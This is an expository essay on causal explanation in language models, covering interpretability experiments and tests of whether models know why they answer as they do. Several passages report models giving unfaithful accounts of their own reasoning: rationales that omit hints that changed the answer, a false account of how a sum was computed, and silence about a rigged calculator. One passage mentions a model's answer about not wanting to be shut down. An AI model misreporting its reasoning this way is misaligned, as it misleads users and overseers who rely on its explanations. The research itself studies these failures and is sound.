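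One study measured how often a model failed to use a concept that it had defined correctly. The rate was 0.55 for recognising examples, and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. Random guessing would score 1 on the recognition scale, so 0.55 means the model answered wrongly a little over a quarter of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Almost everyone who can define a rhyme scheme can also recognise one, so a few good answers are enough to show understanding. If models misunderstand in ways that people don't, the same answers are much weaker evidence that they understand.

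Queloz and Beckmann agree that language models can explain a concept but fail to apply it, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. A good definition may come from one set of mechanisms and a bad example from another, so the bad example doesn't show that the definition was empty. Hills's account of understanding requires the ability both to explain a reason and to apply it to a similar case. On that account, such a model would have only some of the abilities that make up understanding.

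People have gaps too, though often the opposite kind. Most can use a zipper but can't explain how it works. The questions may also have been too hard for people as well as models, though the rhyme example plainly was not. Newer models might do better, and people define most of the concepts tested without mentioning causes. A closer test for this topic would have a model explain how an infection causes a fever and then ask it about a patient whose immune system barely responds.

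### What answers alone leave open

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz say that many sceptics picture language models this way. Such a table could pass any test of a fixed length, as could the stored list of decisions that the theorems about agents could not rule out. A model that correctly answers newly generated questions is very unlikely to rely on a literal table, but it may still rely on a collection of shortcuts, as CLadder shows.

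Wrong answers are also inconclusive. GPT-4o scored both 52.8 and 89.4 per cent on CounterBench with the same network. Someone who saw only the lower score could have wrongly concluded that it could not follow the causal chains.

Deleting a word from a question is an intervention that can show that an answer depends on the word, but not what the network did with it. Deleting "hard" changed GPT-5.2's answer. The deletion might have disrupted a shortcut, or a sound procedure by changing how the network represented one of the causes. Telling these apart would require changing the representation while keeping the question the same.

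## Experiments on the causal structure inside trained networks

A trained network is unusually easy to experiment on because a programmer can read every number inside it, change any of them and run the same question again. A doctor, by contrast, cannot set a single variable in a patient while holding everything else fixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only computing resources limit such experiments. The network is a causal graph in which each internal number is a variable, its parents are the earlier numbers that feed into it, and fixing its value is an intervention.

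Choosing the variables is the hard part. None of the numbers inside the network is labeled "infection", so researchers have to guess which of them together represent it, and then test the guess.

### Copying a value from one run into another

Suppose someone thinks a network adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school. It adds the ones, carries 1 if they come to more than 9, and then adds the tens and the carry. On this hypothesis, some part of the network stands for the carry, which is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

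1. Run the network on 27 + 64. It outputs 91.
2. Run it on 18 + 11, and record the internal values that supposedly stand for the carry.
3. Run it on 27 + 64 again, but replace those values with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same change in the school method. The ones still give a final digit of 1, but the tens are now 2 + 6 with nothing carried, so the answer is 81.

If the network also outputs 81, the chosen values behave as the carry should. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of sums and report how often the network's output matches the method's.

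Causal abstraction generalises the idea. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables so that interventions have matching effects. Write τ for the translation of values and ω for the translation of interventions. Then, for every intervention i in the chosen set,

τ(the network's run under i) = the algorithm's run under ω(i)

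The theory isn't specific to AI. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists earlier uses on weather patterns and human brains.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small network built by hand. The network receives two pairs of numbers and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal ones. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, two neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
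h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the pair is 3 and 3, neurons h₁ and h₂ are both at 0. If it is 3 and 5, they are at 0 and 2. So h₁ = h₂ translates to "same". Copying the two zeros into a run on 3 and 5 makes the rest of the network treat that pair as the same.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. When researchers trained a network on this task, they could not find "same" in any separate group of neurons, but they did find it after rotating the axes along which they measured the neurons' activity. If two neurons have activities x and y, for instance, a variable might correspond to the direction x + y, which neither neuron represents alone. Most features that researchers report in language models are directions of this kind.

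### When every network matches every algorithm

A rotation is a simple translation, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered translations of any complexity. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that, in every layer, some state leads to each possible output. A complicated enough translation can then itself identify the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a state that makes the remaining layers give that answer.

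Their experiments went further than the theorem. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The tested algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched language models 100 per cent of the time, even when their parameters were random and they could not do the task.

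Geiger and colleagues compare this result with the theorems on agents, which raised a similar worry. They accept that a network with a contrived translation does carry out the algorithm in a minimal sense, because anyone who has the translation can control the network with it. But they deny that this explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a contrived translation gives no reason to expect that it will.

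An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When they fitted the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Translations that still work on new inputs are therefore much better evidence. Most researchers also limit themselves to rotations and other linear translations.

Linear translations can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a translation can combine two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal work. Activity along one direction differs between two kinds of input, while activity along the other changes the output. If the translation treats them as a single variable, copying that variable from one run to another changes the output, which makes the network appear to use a distinction that it doesn't use. They found such a variable in a small language model, where it made the model appear to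 choose between "is" and "are" by whether the subject was a man or a woman.

Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit sums right. The researchers used a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation to find a "carry" in the model that did well in the interchange test. When they deleted the two directions that made up this carry, the model still got 98.8 per cent of the sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent when they deleted two random directions. The model can evidently add without this carry, though other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss.

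### A board game and a set of clocks

Some findings are better supported. The best known concerns Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. The network received only a list of the squares played in each game, without the rules or a picture of the board. The next move it ranked highest was illegal about once in 10,000 times.

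Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's activity. The best probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with 26 per cent for a network with random parameters. The researchers then altered the activity to match a board with one disc changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked equally well for boards that could never arise in a real game, which the network could not have memorised.

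These probes were non-linear, which leaves them open to the objection about flexible translations. Geiger and colleagues note that later work questioned whether the probes needed to be non-linear. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black discs from white ones.

Proximate and distal causes are also easy to separate in Othello. The position on the board and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal. The earlier moves matter only because they produced that position, so the position screens them off. Othello-GPT receives only the earlier moves, which are the distal causes, and computes the position, the proximate cause, as an intermediate step.

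Researchers have worked out the whole procedure a network uses for a simpler task, modular addition, in which counting restarts at zero on reaching a fixed number, as on a clock. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the task became famous after a researcher left a network training during a holiday. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but when the researcher came back, it could also solve new sums and had become simpler inside.

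Nanda and colleagues examined a network of this kind that counted up to 112 and then returned to 0, so that 100 + 20 gave 7. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For a candidate answer that is d away from the right one, a circle on which each step turns k/113 of the way round gives the score

cos(2πkd / 113)

The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1, the number next to it scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. A larger k separates neighbours better but also gives some more distant wrong answers scores close to 1. With k = 14, the neighbour scores 0.71, but a number 8 away scores 0.998, because eight steps bring the angle almost back to where it started.

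The network solves this by using five circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the circles all count equally, the right answer scores 5, a number 1 away from it scores −2.0, and a number 8 away scores 1.4. When the researchers removed these five circles from the calculation, the network's answers got worse, but removing the others did not make them worse.

### Months and a diagnosis

Queloz and Beckmann describe a similar discovery in Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the result is not limited to tiny networks trained on one task. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that the model answers "What month is eight months after June?" with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. It converts June to 6 and computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It handles questions about weekdays and times of day the same way. The addition happens in 28 neurons of a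 single layer.

The model uses circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, rather than the twelve-position circle for months that researchers had expected, which would have given February directly. On the circle of 5, the number 14 looks the same as 4, 9 and 19, and the circle of 20 tells them apart. This method of addition doesn't need a carry, since the result on the circle of 100 changes from 91 to 81 only if one of the numbers being added changes. That may be why Llama lost so little when researchers deleted its supposed carry.

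The reuse of the procedure matters more than the procedure itself, because a shared procedure gives some reason to expect correct answers to additions that nobody has tested. If the model had memorised a separate table for months, we could learn nothing from it about how the model handles weekdays.

The most relevant experiment on causes in the world is medical. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom to check for. The model's top answer was disturbed vision, followed by protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

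The model could have reached its answer without representing the disease, by linking the words in the case directly to words that often appear near them. To find out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the first one's computations with units that are easier to interpret, called features. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones and graphed the strongest contributions. In the graph, the symptoms in the case activated features for preeclampsia, and these activated features for its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active.

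When the researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. So the feature was a cause of the original answer, and the model was not working like the signs system in the fever example, which goes straight from one outward sign to another.

The experiment does not show whether the model represents preeclampsia as the cause of the headache. A feature that linked the disease with everything that accompanies it would produce the same result. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by describing a patient whose headache has a known separate cause, such as a blow to the head, and checking whether the headache still activates the preeclampsia feature. The graph also covers only one case and does not show whether the model represents what causes preeclampsia.

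### The taxi network's map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "NW" or "E". The most accurate network learned from rides that followed random routes, and 99 per cent of its turns were legal.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the network's rides implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and jumping over other streets. The network also did much worse when they overrode three quarters of its moves to force the taxi onto detours. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

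In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the same network. They calculated a direction for each of 4,516 intersections from the network's average activity when the taxi was there. In one layer, they could use these directions to recognise 99.6 per cent of the intersections at least nine times out of ten on new rides.

To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers changed only its internal activity, to place the taxi at an intersection next to the destination. They then checked whether the network's next turn would reach the destination from there. It did for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, though an intersection counted as a success if even one attempt worked.

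The streets were harder to recover. The researchers activated the direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network also represents the bearing of the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. Without it, the taxi still makes legal turns but seldom reaches a distant destination.

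Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to the network's representation of the taxi's location. The 4,516 directions share a small part of the network's activity, so many of them overlap. Rides began 9 moves from the destination in training, but a median of 32 moves away in the test that produced the tangled map. When a taxi has travelled for a long time and is still far from its destination, the signal for its current intersection weakens and signals for other intersections interfere. The network can then pick a turn that is legal only at another intersection. Many of these confusions don't cause an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

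If this diagnosis is right, removing the interference should prevent illegal turns, and it largely did:

| What went wrong | Share of illegal turns | Probability of an illegal turn removed by clearing the interference |
|---|---|---|
| A similar intersection had the strongest signal | 25% | 80% |
| The right intersection was strongest, but others were active too | 24% | 90% |
| The signal was so weak that an unrelated intersection took over | 29% | 63% |
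| A signal to give up and stop was active | 16% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also argued that the network should accept the same continuations for two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, and they found that it often didn't. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs. The network placed both taxis at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, so the errors arose later in the route.

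Vafa and colleagues were right that nobody should rely on this network for an unusual journey, since it makes at least one illegal turn on a quarter of the rides with forced detours. But they were wrong to infer that it had no accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues' interventions changed where the taxi went in the way that the map predicts, which would not happen if the map existed only in the researchers' analysis. This answers a sceptic who objects that they knew the true map and looked for it, although a quarter of the streets did fail the stricter test. Fixing the network therefore requires improving its tracking of its position on long rides, and more training on the streets would help little.

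### Several mechanisms for one answer

Queloz and Beckmann argue that it is usually wrong to speak of *the* mechanism behind a language model's answer. Their best evidence comes from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in which Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for circuits in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They searched for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others switched off, then repeated the search with a penalty for using the same connections again. If the task depended on one circuit, the searches should have kept finding it. Instead, twenty searches found several circuits that overlapped very little. Three connections looked at first like a common core, but when the researchers excluded any one of them, the model could still perform the task well enough by another route.

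Other parts of a network can also take over during a single run. When GPT-2 has to complete a sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, certain components copy "Mary" into the answer. If researchers suppress one of them, later components that had contributed little make up for it. A suppression test can therefore miss a real cause, because the output may change little.

Mechanisms can also work against each other. One group of researchers found a circuit in a model that correctly determines from an argument's form alone whether it is valid. The model still tends to reject valid arguments with absurd premises, such as "all apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms respond to the content and outweigh the circuit.

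In other cases, a poor mechanism prevails. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, using data in which certain actors' names were associated with good or bad reviews. The model classified the reviews reliably, but some components used the name to push the classification one way before the network had finished processing the review. Replacing the name with one that had the opposite association often reversed the classification. The name and the rest of the review normally led to the same answer, so accuracy on ordinary reviews could not show which had produced it.

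Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of the last digit, but the explanation it generates when asked is the standard method taught in school.

### A complete account of an output

In one sense, a complete causal account of any network's output already exists. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters and performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Anyone with the model could print them all in order. That record would come close to Railton's ideal text for everything that happened between the question and the answer. But Queloz and Beckmann argue that it would not by itself show a doctor whether the model had relied on the disease or on the wording of the notes. A reader would learn very little from this complete account because it is written in the wrong variables.

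An explanation is complete only relative to a set of variables, so even with better variables, researchers still have to choose which ones to include. In a network with back-ups, switching off any single component may not change the output, while switching off certain combinations does. With only 20 components, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to switch off. A shorter explanation would be that any of several circuits would have been enough to produce the answer. The name "Mary" in the sentence may then explain the answer better than whichever component copied it, just as the contaminated well may explain a family's infection better than the particular route by which it reached them.

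These problems grow with the size of the model. The preeclampsia graph began with millions of connections, and the researchers had to prune most of them. The graph also groups everything the substitute network could not reproduce as unexplained error. Features have also proved less clear than they first seemed. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model reported different features, and a feature that seemed to represent God might respond to any vaguely religious text.

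Researchers disagree about how much of this they can overcome. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "dark matter" that nobody can observe. Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of the neuron signals had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this important work but thinks some people exaggerated it, partly by comparing the 90 per cent with an older figure of 1.7 per cent that measured something else. Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what each neuron does would not show how thousands of them combine to produce a diagnosis.

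At least one leading team, Neel Nanda's at Google DeepMind, has stopped aiming for a full explanation. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had turned to safety problems on which it can test its progress with today's models.

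## Tests of whether models know the causes of their own outputs

A model's statement about a fever has causes of its own, and one can draw them as a graph:

training data and objective → parameters

parameters and prompt → internal activity → output

The prompt and the computation it sets off are the proximate causes of a model's output. The training data and training objective are distal causes, because they affect the output only through the parameters. Anyone with the parameters and the prompt could calculate the probability of every possible output without seeing the training data, so the parameters and prompt screen it off. For example, if a ward stamp in the prompt leads a model to output "fever", the stamp is a proximate cause, and a distal cause is that the training data contained many feverish patients from that ward.

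### A sum and the explanation of it

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using the same method they used on its preeclampsia diagnosis. They found two parallel routes. On the approximate route, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other route, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table, activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

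The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 again within this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

The model's explanation correctly describes a way to add 36 and 59, but not the way the model added them. The researchers think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe the school method, and separately learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until the sums came out right. Nothing made the explanation match the procedure, so the explanation can be false without the model hiding anything.

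Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this method has a weakness because the graphs describe a substitute network trained to imitate the model. They accept that an intervention reduces the problem if its effect appears in the original model's output. Such an intervention exists for addition. The table-like feature for 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, since 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's year changed to 1998.

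### Whether stated reasons mention the hints

Changing a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions the change is easier than tracing the model's computation. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, and wrote reasoning that defended the choice without mentioning the pattern.

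Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

Later models vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added the same six kinds of hint to 498 questions and tested twelve openly downloadable reasoning models. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

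A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a nurse who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

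Researchers can also intervene on the reasoning itself. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test that deleted one sentence at a time and checked whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, it changed for fewer than 18 per cent of the sentences. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, depended more on their sentences. But a sentence may contribute to the answer even if others can replace it, as with a network's back-up components.

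### What people report about their choices

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which people were wrong about why they had done something. In one of their own, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. In another experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was well known, or that their mother used it.

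Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard about such a situation guessed much the same reasons that participants gave. They concluded that people explain their choices by applying common beliefs about what usually affects such choices, rather than by observing the causes. Claude's explanation of its sum fits this description, because anyone who had been to school could have given it.

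Shoppers in the stocking experiment may have been partly right about why they chose the last pair. They probably examined the pairs from left to right, and the last pair may have made a better impression. If so, "it felt softer" correctly names a proximate cause of the choice but leaves out the pair's position, which made it feel softer. Similarly, a hint might make the argument for an answer look stronger, and the model's reasoning would then include the argument but not the hint. That omission would still matter to a person relying on the explanation, because if the hint had pointed to another answer, another argument would probably have looked strong.

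### Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders suggests testing whether a model can report facts about itself that an observer with the same outside evidence could not work out. A model that could do this would have something like what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the term using hunger. A person can tell that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, whereas other people have to infer it.

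Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter, and trained another to predict the same features from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did. However, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the first model may have simulated its own run, working out what it would answer and then reading off the second letter. It would learn nothing from this about why it gives that answer.

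Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations more directly. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. Other models then predicted what it would conclude about a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation brought about:

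gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 80 to 84 per cent accuracy, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20 per cent of the possible improvement. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains for 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

To see how much of this came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

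| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than an outsider's, which supports the view that models have some privileged access to the causes of their outputs. But an outsider's explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

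Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all the predictors. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and cited the principle of not taking active measures. But when the car was heading for the women instead, it chose to swerve into the men.

Other apparent cases of self-knowledge disappeared when researchers added controls. A model could identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, but only from surface features of the text that anyone could use. In another experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict these labels just as well from the input alone. When they made the labels independent of the text's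 meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

Training can improve self-reports. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly generated weights for features such as price. The models then reported the weights fairly accurately, although nobody had told them the values. Belinda Li and colleagues found that models trained to describe their own internal features did so better than other models could. These results show that models can learn to report what drives a decision, but not that ordinary models do so. The reports may also draw on stored facts about the model rather than on the decision as it happens.

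### Inserting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided outside cues by changing the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. To get a pattern for "dust", for example, he recorded the activity of Claude models just before they answered a request to talk about dust, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to a model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then named it correctly. The report had to come first because the model could otherwise have inferred the concept from its own words.

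Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The company's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the patterns didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes can't explain the result. In one failure, with "ocean" injected, the model responded that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

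In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he had also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have checked its earlier internal activity, and not just the text, to decide whether the word was its own.

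Researchers disagree about what the model detects. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude in this way, because only Anthropic can alter its activity, but they reproduced the basic result with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. They then added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unaltered and used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported an injected thought here too. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sense that something is unusual.

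*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it locates the injection. So the reports depend on the model's internal state. But a model could notice that something is unusual without knowing why it produced a particular diagnosis.

### Translating internal activity into text

If models report their internal states badly, another network might be able to describe those states instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modified copies of a model together. One copy receives the numbers from a single point in the model's activity and writes a short English description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training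 rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. For three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the original numbers.

The descriptions have led to findings that other methods confirmed. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer was 491 and gave it a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before using the calculator and later relied on that stored result. A graph of the features involved supported this explanation.

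However, individual claims in the descriptions are unreliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four translators that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model was processing. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Yet a reader with only the descriptions could answer 79 to 86 per cent of questions about features such as the text's topic and tense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found claims about general themes more reliable than specific ones, and they trust a claim more if it recurs at several points in the text.

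Further training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level, while Lek and colleagues, who trained translators for three open models, found that errors increased as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld explain that this can happen because the reconstruction needs a description that identifies the internal state, and a false description can do that if it is distinctive enough. In Leibniz's terms, the training rewards a nominal definition of the state, even one that is wrong about what the state does.

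However, Lek and colleagues' figures measure agreement with the text, and a model's activity can contain things that aren't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on models trained to hint at a secret word but never write it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, which also counts against the suspicion that translators merely rewrite the nearby text. But even an accurate translation would give knowledge of the model to whoever reads it, not to the model itself.

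### Tracing an output to training

A model has even less to go on when the question is how training led to an output, because it normally keeps no record of what it was trained on. Researchers can estimate the answer with influence functions. These ask how much more probable an output y would be if a particular passage z had counted slightly more in training:

influence of z on y ≈ −∇log P(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

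Here ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on the passage changes with each parameter, and ∇log P(y) describes how the log-probability of the output changes. The matrix H describes how steeply the error on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters are adjusted. The formula thus estimates the effect of an intervention on the training data without retraining the model.

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages tended to share words with the output in small models, but more often shared its theme in the largest, where stories about survival, for example, influenced an answer about not wanting to be shut down. The influence was usually spread over many passages, so a complete account of where a model learned something might be a very long list. The method is also approximate, and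 it ranks passages without showing what the model learned from them.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued from the training objective that a network trained to predict text should make more mistakes when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did much better overall but still made more mistakes when the answer was improbable.

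This distal explanation resembles the one about the contaminated well. It predicts a pattern of errors across many tasks and models, whichever circuits produce them. It helps less than a trace of the computation would in explaining a single wrong letter.

Models can accurately describe some effects of their training. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on economic choices in which the preferred option was always the riskier one, without ever using words such as "risk". When asked to describe its attitude, the model used words like "bold". Models trained to write insecure computer code described their code as insecure. These reports correctly describe a disposition that the training produced and that influences the outputs, but they don't identify the training examples that caused it. The training may also have changed the choices and the self-descriptions in parallel, without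 the model examining its own disposition.

An incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same gap between a disposition and its origin. The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Translations of its activity showed that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and it still answered in Russian when researchers changed the vodka to champagne. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The proximate cause, the model's representation of the user, was present in its activity, but people had to search the training data to find the distal cause.

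### Whether this counts against understanding the subject

Teachers often infer that a pupil who can't explain something doesn't understand it. Queloz and Beckmann think this inference works for people because their abilities to explain, predict and correct usually go together, but that it can fail for language models. They compare a model to a jury with new members every day, who read the notes left by earlier members and add their own. Asking the model for its reasons is then like asking the last day's jurors to explain the verdict, and a poor answer doesn't show that the earlier deliberation was poor.

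The addition case supports the view that a model can understand a subject without knowing what causes its own outputs. "Carry the 1" is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95. Claude's answer would therefore count in its favour on Hills's account, in which understanding concerns the reasons a fact is true, not the causes of one's belief in it. The model also adds correctly in settings as different as a sum and a journal reference. It was wrong only about how it had produced its answer. People don't know what their neurons do when they add, yet we still say they understand arithmetic.

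Some philosophers would still give self-knowledge a role. Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which is a true belief produced by a reliable ability, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a view of how one came by the belief and why that source is reliable. A model that misreports its own workings could have animal knowledge about fevers but lack reflective knowledge. Its knowledge would then be of a lower grade, but it might still understand how infections cause fevers.

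Not knowing how one reached an answer does more harm when the process has gone wrong. A doctor who realises that a ward stamp has swayed her can set it aside and look at the patient again, using what she knows about infection. A model with the same medical information but no sign that the stamp influenced it lacks that reason to reconsider.

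## Whether a system that models only proximate causes understands what it says

Four systems output "this patient will have a fever". The signs system links fever only with outward signs, the infection system represents that infection causes fever, and the chain system represents the whole sequence from exposure to fever. The idle system also represents the whole sequence, but doesn't use it, because a ward stamp determines its output. Which of the four understand what they say depends on what understanding is, and several recent proposals are precise enough to apply to them.

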